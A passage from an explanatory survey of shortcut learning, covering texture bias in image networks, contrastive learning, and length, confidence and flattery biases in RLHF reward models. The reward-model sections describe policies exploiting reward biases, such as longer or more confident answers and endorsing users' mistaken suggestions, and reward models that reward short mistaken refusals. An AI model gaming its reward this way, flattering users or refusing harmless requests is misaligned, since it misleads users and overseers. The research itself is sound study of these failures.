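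One of their control experiments shows why this overlap matters. They replaced the averaged targets with two arbitrary vectors, one for each class. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2 per cent on synthetic composites like those in training, but it fell as low as 11.7 per cent on real photographs. A network can therefore learn to ignore pasted backgrounds and lose much of its ability to recognise objects elsewhere, so a remedy that works on Waterbirds still needs to be tested on ordinary photographs.

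## Texture, augmentation and contrastive learning in image models

It is harder to separate an object's shape from its surface than to paste the object onto a new background, because a photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with *style transfer*, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. When they redrew a photograph of a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, labelled it "Indian elephant".

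### The texture-bias claim

They started with 160 objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 textures. The textures were mostly patches of animal skin or fur, or images filled with many copies of one object. They kept only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, then combined them into 1,280 images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

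| | Answers matching shape (%) | Answers matching texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

These percentages leave out the many answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither cue. In a later test of a ResNet-50 on images of this kind, 11.7 per cent of all answers matched the shape, 48.4 per cent matched the texture and about 40 per cent matched neither.

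Networks may rely on texture more than shape partly because they can classify most ImageNet photographs with little information about shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still had the right class among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made a version of ImageNet by replacing each photograph's surface patterns with those of a randomly chosen painting. On these images, the patch network's score fell to 10 per cent.

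A ResNet-50 trained on the painted images classified by shape in 81 per cent of the cases where shape and texture conflicted, so the architecture can rely on shape when texture doesn't predict the label. This network also transferred better to the other kind of image, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on painted ones. The network trained on painted images was also more robust to almost every distortion tested, except blurring.

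### Cropping, colour and blur

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith looked for less drastic remedies than training on paintings. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using one or the other as the label. On Navon letters, where both tasks are equally solvable, the networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture. This suggests that the preference for texture comes more from ImageNet training than from the architecture.

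"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traces part of the networks' bias towards texture to *augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images while keeping their labels. The usual random crop keeps between 8 and 100 per cent of an image's area and resizes it to a standard size. A small crop of a dog may show plenty of fur but no outline, which makes shape less reliable than texture. With centred crops instead, the share of shape answers rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50, and it also rose in the other three networks tested.

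Colour distortion, blur and noise also increased the share of shape answers. The next table adds one change at a time to the training of a ResNet-50:

| Training | Shape answers in conflicts (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
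| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The final network lost 5.5 points on ImageNet, which is unsurprising if texture helps to distinguish classes of similar shape, such as some dog breeds. Colour distortion alone produced most of the gain on sketches. The last two changes raised the share of shape answers by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, so a stronger preference for shape doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar images.

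Shape was still decodable from the texture-biased ResNet-50, as it was from AlexNet. A linear decoder recovered shape from the last convolutional layer with 66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 6.25 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell after pooling, so some shape information became harder to decode just before the network's output.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with texture, and it spreads these cues over the background, so they cover more of the image than the object does. The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a forced choice shows which cue is more salient, and a network may depend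 on a different cue in ordinary photographs.

Their alternative is to suppress one feature in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. To suppress texture, they apply a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to suppress colour, they convert the image to grey. To suppress shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffle them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole outline (*global shape*). A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears (*local shape*).

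Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time people chose from written names and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
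| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when texture was weak, but lost almost three quarters of it when the small squares were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe, with more augmentation and longer training, nearly halved this drop in accuracy for the same architecture. The recipe didn't help every architecture. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, still kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy without local shape.

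They then applied the method to ResNet-50s trained on five datasets from each of three domains. On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt performance the most. Removing colour caused a large drop on most medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to smoothing. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so texture may well be the core feature there rather than a shortcut.

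### Preference and dependence

A conflict test and a suppression test can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose a network's output is y + 2a, where y is +1 or −1 according to the shape and a is +1 or −1 according to the texture. When shape and texture conflict, the output always follows texture, so the network would appear completely texture-biased in a conflict test. But if a researcher removes texture by setting a to 0, the output is y, which is always right. Removing shape doesn't cause errors either. The network would therefore appear to depend on neither feature in a suppression test.

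A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when both are present. It comes closer to measuring reliance because it changes one feature while trying to hold the other fixed. A suppression test shows whether the remaining features are enough to classify the image. The ResNet-50 could therefore classify by texture in 78 per cent of conflicts and still keep 80 per cent of its accuracy without much texture.

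Burgert and colleagues do undermine the claim that the networks relied on texture alone in those conflicts. The 2018 experiments counted a picture filled with bottles as a texture, but such a picture also contains many small bottle shapes. It is safer to conclude from both tests that the older networks relied heavily on local detail, part of which was texture in the narrow sense.

The suppression results also have weaknesses. By the researchers' own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about half the texture in place, so removing all of it might have reduced accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Shuffling creates artificial edges between squares, as the researchers acknowledge, and these edges may cause errors in addition to those caused by the missing shape. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which may contain several good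 cues at once. That would make the loss of any one cue look less serious.

### Making a feature irrelevant on purpose

Augmentation can change how much a network relies on a feature by changing how well that feature predicts the label. Suppose an object's colour agrees with its label in 90 per cent of the training photographs. Recolouring every photograph at random while keeping its label lowers colour's predictivity to 0.5. Colour is then an irrelevant feature, and any response to it tends to raise the loss, as with brightness in the three-feature model.

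If the program recolours only half the photographs, colour's predictivity falls to 0.7, the average of 0.9 for the unchanged photographs and 0.5 for the recoloured ones. In the three-feature model, the shortcut would then initially grow at a rate of 6.4 instead of 12.8. This may be why more frequent augmentation shifted the networks further towards shape.

Blur and noise remove or obscure fine detail in some of the images without giving objects a misleading texture, so the network needs another feature to classify those images. Small crops do the same to outlines, so an augmentation can weaken a core feature by accident. Choosing augmentations therefore also means choosing what the network should ignore, though it learns to ignore only the kinds of variation present in its training images.

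### Agreement between two views

In *contrastive learning* this choice matters even more, because training uses no labels for what the images show. The program alters each image twice, for instance by cropping it and distorting its colours, and the network turns each altered view into a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two views of the same image and dissimilar lists for views of different images. Researchers then usually train a linear classifier on these lists to see what the network has learned.

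Let s⁺ be the similarity between a view and its partner, and s₁, s₂ and so on its similarities to views of other images. Each lies between −1 and 1. The usual loss for one view is

−ln[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ))]

where τ, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of the other images. With τ = 0.2, a partner at 0.9 and one other image at 0.1, the loss is about 0.018.

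In contrastive learning, the label is in effect the identity of the original image. A feature is predictive if both augmented views of an image share it and other images lack it. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so without colour distortion a network can match views by colour. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) recall in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that this makes the network's representation significantly worse.

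Contrastive training doesn't seem to produce a preference for shape by itself. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested SimCLR, a contrastive method, on the conflict images. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR classified by shape in 37.0 per cent of conflicts, compared with 21.9 per cent after ordinary training with labels. But training with labels and SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4 per cent, so the augmentations probably account for the difference.

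### A few bits displace an image

Augmentation can remove only the shortcuts that someone has anticipated. To test the effect of a shortcut that survives augmentation, Chen and colleagues added a random number to each image. They wrote the number in binary and stored each bit in its own channel, alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same number.

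On CIFAR-10, adding fewer than 15 bits ruined the representation by making the network ignore the photograph completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches didn't prevent this, and a lower temperature helped only slightly.

A few bits probably suffice because the network only has to pick out a view's partner from the other images in the batch. In a batch of 1,024 images, a random 5-bit number is shared with about 32 others, a 10-bit number with about one, and a 15-bit number with almost none. At that point the number alone identifies the partner, and the photograph can add very little. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the same number of matches, so 30 bits would require more than a billion images to produce about one match. A *variational autoencoder*, which learns by reconstructing its input, suffered much less from the added bits, presumably because it cannot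 reconstruct a photograph from a random number.

Visible objects can displace each other in a network's representation in the same way. Chen and colleagues overlaid ImageNet photographs with handwritten digits. When they used only a few different digit images, many photographs shared the same one, so the digit did little to help a contrastive network match views of the same photograph. As they used more digit images, the network's representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. The number of digit images hardly affected networks trained with ImageNet's labels.

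In another test, each image contained two digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged the other. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier then recognised digits of the smaller size:

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 (%) | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 (%) | Training with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
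| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scored 16.5 per cent, so contrastive training taught the network almost nothing about the small digit when the other digit was at its largest. Random crops sometimes cut the small digit out of a view, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the small digit's size never changed. Size made the larger digit more available, as it did with Hermann and colleagues' circles and squares. The network had to learn both digits to predict the labels, but it could satisfy the contrastive loss by learning only one.

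### Attempts to keep more features

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss while ignoring either colour or shape. Their proof uses an idealised setting with unlimited other images, in which each feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere. A network that outputs only colour then gives matching views the same output and spreads different images as widely as possible, which minimises the loss. A network that outputs only shape does equally well.

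A network with a lower loss can represent some features worse. Among 33 networks trained with different settings on the Trifeature images, those with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse.

One response is to make the matching harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing other images that the network represents as similar. On Trifeature, both methods improved the network's representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Robinson and colleagues explain this trade-off with a second proof, which shows that if every image in a comparison has the same colour, the best network for such comparisons ignores colour because it can't help to identify the matching image. Training on harder comparisons therefore tends to make the network neglect different features.

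Their own method, *implicit feature modification*, keeps the original comparison and adds a harder version, which subtracts a small amount ε from the partner's similarity and adds ε to all the others. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.1, the similarities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.049. Learning further features can therefore still reduce the loss after an easy one has separated the images. Training on the average of the two losses also preserves the incentive to use the easy feature.

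On Trifeature, this improved the decoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4 to at most 81.1 per cent. On lung scans, the share of variation explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some other outcomes barely changed. The method reduces the problem but does not guarantee that the network will learn a particular feature.

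Another possibility is to change the augmentations. *Feature Dropout* (2022) disputes the usual advice that they must preserve the label, so that a distorted photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In the two-digit images, for example, if a program sometimes erased the large digit from one view, the network would need the small digit to match that pair. That view would lose its label for the task of classifying large digits, but the large digit would survive in the other pairs, so the network could learn both. If the program erased it every time, the large digit would be useless for matching. Whether an augmentation preserves the label also depends on the task, and people often use one contrastive network for several tasks.

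### Symmetry built into the model

Augmentation teaches invariance through examples, but a designer can also build it into the model. Take any classifier f and average its output over the eight rotations and reflections of a square image:

g(x) = ⅛[f(T₁x) + f(T₂x) + … + f(T₈x)]

Rotating x by 90 degrees only changes the order of the eight terms, so g stays exactly the same. This holds for every image, including kinds that were not in the training data.

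D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, tested whether invariance protects a model from shortcuts. They compared four small simulated quantum circuits that classified images of 16 by 16 pixels. All four had 24 trainable angles and the same layout, so a difference in size couldn't explain the results. Two models were invariant, one through averaging and the other through a symmetric circuit with a symmetric final measurement. The third combined the symmetric circuit with an asymmetric measurement, and the fourth had an asymmetric circuit. The four tasks involved handwritten digits, synthetic shapes, galaxies and red blood cells, with 20 or 40 training images each.

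The researchers put a small bright watermark in one corner of every training image of the first class, and in the corner 90 degrees further round for the second class. The two models without full symmetry classified test images almost perfectly when the watermark's position matched the class, but fell to chance when the researchers moved it. On the three tasks with real images, the models were also close to chance when the watermark was absent. The symmetric circuit gave no protection without a symmetric measurement, because the output could still depend on the watermark's position.

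Moving the watermark did not affect the invariant models, which had learned the content of the images instead. This result also depended on the digits, galaxies and cells appearing in random orientations. If every digit had been upright, no rotation could have turned an image with the watermark to the digit's upper left into one with the watermark to its upper right, and even an invariant model might have used the watermark's position.

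Invariance can reduce accuracy when orientation is informative. On upright digits without watermarks, the model with the asymmetric circuit was more accurate than the fully symmetric one, although the asymmetric model's accuracy dropped to 64 per cent when the digits were rotated.

The galaxies were a partial exception, because removing the watermark lowered the invariant models' accuracy there too. These models still responded to the watermark's brightness, though not to its position, so removing it shifted their output by almost the same amount for both classes and pushed many galaxies across the decision threshold. Adjusting the threshold restored the accuracy.

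As a control, D'Ambruoso and colleagues used a bright patch in the centre for one class and bright patches in all four corners for the other. Rotations and reflections leave both patterns unchanged, so symmetry would not lead a model to ignore them. All four models learned this cue and fell to chance without it.

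## Response length in reward models

Augmentation and built-in symmetry can make a network ignore a feature completely, which is safe only if the feature is irrelevant to the task. The length of an answer is somewhat relevant to its quality, because some questions need more explanation than others. But a preference for length is also the best-known shortcut in *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a mistaken preference in the reward model can change how a language model writes.

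### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model learns from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt x and two answers, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The network usually starts as a language model. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe, a linear layer then turns its representation of the prompt and answer into a score, r. The difference between the two scores gives the probability that the chosen answer wins:

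P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Reward models are trained to minimise −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the preferred response being better. This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the difference in scores as the margin, so learning an easy feature can reduce the gradient available for learning a harder one, as it can in other classifiers.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model, or *policy*, writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A simpler use of a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, in which the policy writes N answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one.

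### Why length is an easy cue

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) provided early evidence that reward models favour longer answers. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), it found that the longer answer was preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models amplified this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time and nothing else is known, the best-fitting difference in scores between the longer and shorter answers is only ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

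Length also seems easy to extract. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the effect of length by removing a single direction from a reward model's last layer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) found that the neurons most correlated with length and four other surface features were mostly in early layers. Both results come from trained reward models, so they don't show how available length was before training.

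### Length, format and agreement in current models

The RM-Bench test measures the effect of style by rewriting each correct and each incorrect answer in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal ones the styles match, and on Hard ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate. Wang and colleagues reproduce these accuracies:

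| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first two models usually scored the wrong answer higher when it was longer or better formatted. The last model was much less sensitive to style, though its accuracy still fell 10.5 points from Easy to Hard.

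Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They compared both versions with an incorrect answer of 184 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the long versions, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, were less accurate when the correct answer was long. On the broader RewardBench 2 test, however, the Skywork-V2 Llama model's scores still correlated positively with length (0.27), so the direction of a length bias can depend on the prompts.

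Surface features other than length also affect reward models. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, was 90.8 per cent accurate when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1 per cent accurate when it had fewer. The two groups contain different questions, so punctuation may not explain the whole gap. In a more controlled test, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent across five reward models.

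They also tested agreement with the user, using only questions that each model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the Skywork-V2 Qwen model with 8 billion parameters favoured that answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the Skywork-V2 Llama model, 58 per cent for Allen AI's model and 63 per cent for the DeBERTa model.

### A partly relevant feature

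Suppose half of all prompts need detail, and the longer answer is better 80 per cent of the time. On the other half, the shorter answer is better 60 per cent of the time. The longer answer is then better in 60 per cent of comparisons overall. A reward model given only the prompt and the length of each answer would be right 60 per cent of the time if it always preferred the longer answer, and 70 per cent if it preferred the longer answer only when the prompt needed detail. If it were invariant to length, it would be right 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance.

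The best rule here depends on the type of prompt, rewarding length for some prompts and penalising it for others. A fixed bonus or penalty for length can't do this. Simplicity bias would favour the fixed bonus because it is easier to learn, and subtracting that bonus afterwards doesn't teach the model when length is useful.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character in the answer. On an earlier version of RewardBench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent when the better answer was shorter, and lowered it from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent when the better answer was longer. Overall accuracy rose by 3 points.

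They also tested a method that uses local regression to estimate each length's average effect on the score, then subtracts it. With this method, FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent on Easy and rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on Hard. A fully invariant model would have been equally accurate on both, so the regression had given the model a preference for plain, short answers.

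The length penalty's effect on models trained with the reward model is harder to judge. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM, a small reward model, to label data for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding the length penalty to GRM lowered the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. But GPT-4 Turbo also judged the responses and may itself be biased toward longer ones. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent.

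### Bias substitution

Correcting for length can also change other features of the answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training may then exploit a correlated feature, such as confidence or flattery.

Their argument begins with how researchers usually correct a reward model. They estimate the weight of length on a fixed *audit set* of answers and subtract its contribution from the score. On that set, the linear reliance on length becomes zero by construction, and the weights of the other features stay the same. But the policy trained on the corrected score will write different answers. The ideal policy under RLHF is

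π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of c. If the score is a × length + b × confidence, training raises average confidence by (b + ca)/β. Removing the reward for length, by setting a to zero, changes this increase by −ca/β. If longer answers contain more hedging, c is negative, so removing the reward raises confidence. With c = −0.5, a = 1 and β = 1, average confidence after training is half a standard deviation higher than it would be with the length reward.

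The reward model's weight on confidence doesn't change in this example. The reward for length had indirectly encouraged hedging, and the correction removed that encouragement. The size of the effect depends on how strongly length and hedging are correlated in the policy's answers, which may differ from the correlation in the audit set.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by what happens to the true quality of the answers and to the other spurious features:

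| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no score computed on the audit set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer in it. To prove this, they construct four starting policies that each lead to a different outcome with the same reward model, correction and audit set. This shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. They also prove that measuring quality and the other features in the policy's answers before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the four outcomes. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes.

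The argument depends on researchers being able to list the features that matter and say which are spurious. Substitution won't occur if the target feature is uncorrelated with other spurious features in the policy's answers, as when c is zero, or if the policy was hardly exploiting length in the first place. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a correction that reduced both length and flattery would count as a "contaminated" success.

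To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). At the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, but multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't have these effects, so the penalty caused them.

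It is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may reduce accuracy directly by leaving less room to work towards a fact. The reward model was also one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected for length, so an added length penalty may have been excessive from the start.

The evidence on flattery is weaker. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, but how often the policy gave in to users didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

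Lamparth and colleagues also retested the regression method on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. Within individual prompts, however, four of the models now preferred shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so this bias affects which answer wins, even though it doesn't show up in the pooled correlation.

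### Separating the representation

Yang and colleagues don't name length in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's final representation into two parts, "causal" and "non-causal", and calculates the score from the causal part alone. Three further terms in the loss shape the split:

1. An *information bottleneck* penalises the causal part for carrying more detail than it needs to predict preferences.
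2. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so the non-causal part must keep what the causal part discards.
3. A second predictor tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part. The gradient from this predictor reaches the rest of the network with its sign reversed, which trains the network to remove predictive information from that part.

This loss separates features by whether they predict preference, not by whether they cause it. If a shortcut such as length predicts preference in the training data, the third term pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the preference loss draws it into the causal part. The bottleneck may still help, because the penalty for keeping a weakly predictive feature can outweigh the benefit.

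CausalRM was nevertheless less affected by a planted shortcut than this analysis would suggest. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of chosen answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94 per cent of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with a user's opinion.

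CausalRM was also more accurate overall than the standard model. It identified the better answer 85.6 per cent of the time on new kinds of maths problems, compared with 83.0, and 62.3 per cent of the time on new kinds of dialogue, compared with 59.7. The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of correct maths answers, while the other models gave longer ones lower scores. But answers of different lengths may also come from problems of different difficulty, and no one tested the usual preference for longer answers.

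### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues keep the standard reward model and change how much each training pair counts. They first train a model based on Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs, then use noisy gradient steps to sample many networks with similar weights. For each pair j and each RM-Bench split i, they calculate a *susceptibility*:

χᵢⱼ = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

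If the sampled networks that fit a pair unusually well also do well on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. Next they choose a target, d = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. The new weights are

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺d)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest set of changes expected to produce the target, and α sets their strength. About 5 per cent of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the chosen and rejected answers. They then train a new model on the reweighted data.

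On chat prompts, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard almost disappeared. Easy fell from 90.5 to 65.5 per cent and Hard rose from 29.9 to 65.9, while Normal stayed at about 74.

The reweighting also showed that suppressing a partly relevant feature can lower accuracy. Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response is to answer, which usually takes more words than a mistaken refusal. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0 per cent without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons, so a model can learn to rely less on length in general and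 still prefer full answers where they are needed.

A *length-only baseline* tested whether the susceptibilities were necessary. It lowered a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one, but did not change the weights of pairs with extreme length differences. In a single run, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0 per cent. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the full method in the same run.

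This comparison is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues, as they acknowledge, didn't tune the baseline. Its weights fell by about 2.5 for every standard deviation of extra length, while the full method's fell by only about 0.13 on average, so the baseline swapped the labels of many pairs simply because the chosen answer was moderately longer. A baseline whose weights fell less steeply with length might do much better.

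### Less reliance or better judgement

On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures how much a reward model relies on style, and the average accuracy over all three splits measures its overall performance. If accuracy is higher on Hard than on Easy, the model tends to score plainer answers higher.

| Remedy | Gap, before → after (points) | Average accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
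| Length penalty (FsfairX) | 38.6 → 22.8 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Length regression (FsfairX) | 38.6 → −20.4 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Reweighting, three targets | 45.2 → 17.0 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | 45.2 → 29.4 | 66.9 → 68.6 |
| Length-only reweighting | 45.6 → −25.7 | 66.5 → 61.7 |

Reweighting with three targets mainly reduced reliance on length. Reweighting with fifteen targets, which were set separately for each kind of prompt, also improved the average on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Since the method uses RM-Bench losses to set the weights, the RewardBench 2 result is better evidence about judgement in general. By contrast, CausalRM improved accuracy on several independent test sets, but there is little direct evidence about whether it reduces reliance on length.

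Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from the last layer, which, like last-layer retraining, leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04 on one set of prompts, but best-of-64 accuracy on maths problems rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The same approach couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

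The largest improvement in both respects came from new data. An earlier Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2 per cent on Normal comparisons and 49.3 on Hard ones. Its successor, from a series trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 95.0 and 86.5. But this successor is the same Skywork-V2 Llama model that gave higher scores to answers agreeing with mistaken users in 31 per cent of cases.

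## Irrelevant text and training-only instructions in prompts

Much of the text in a language model's prompt is irrelevant to the task. A search may return web pages about something else, and a coding assistant may read long logs before it makes a small change. Ideally, this text would not affect the answer. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant information could substantially reduce language models' accuracy on arithmetic problems. It barely changes the average accuracy of more recent models, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that accuracy still rises in some cases and falls in others.

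### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When an irrelevant page is added before each question, the model gets four of those 80 wrong and four of the other 20 right. Accuracy is still 80 per cent, although eight answers have changed between right and wrong.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures that don't cancel in this way. Let Δᵢ be the change in the probability of a correct answer to question i. *Instability* is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

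(1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. In the example, instability is 8 per cent. The ten worst-affected questions include the four that went from right to wrong, so worst-tail degradation is 40 per cent.

They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The irrelevant text was about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters. For each question, they collected 20 answers without this text and 20 with it, spread over ten versions of the text.

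| Model and benchmark | Average change (points) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
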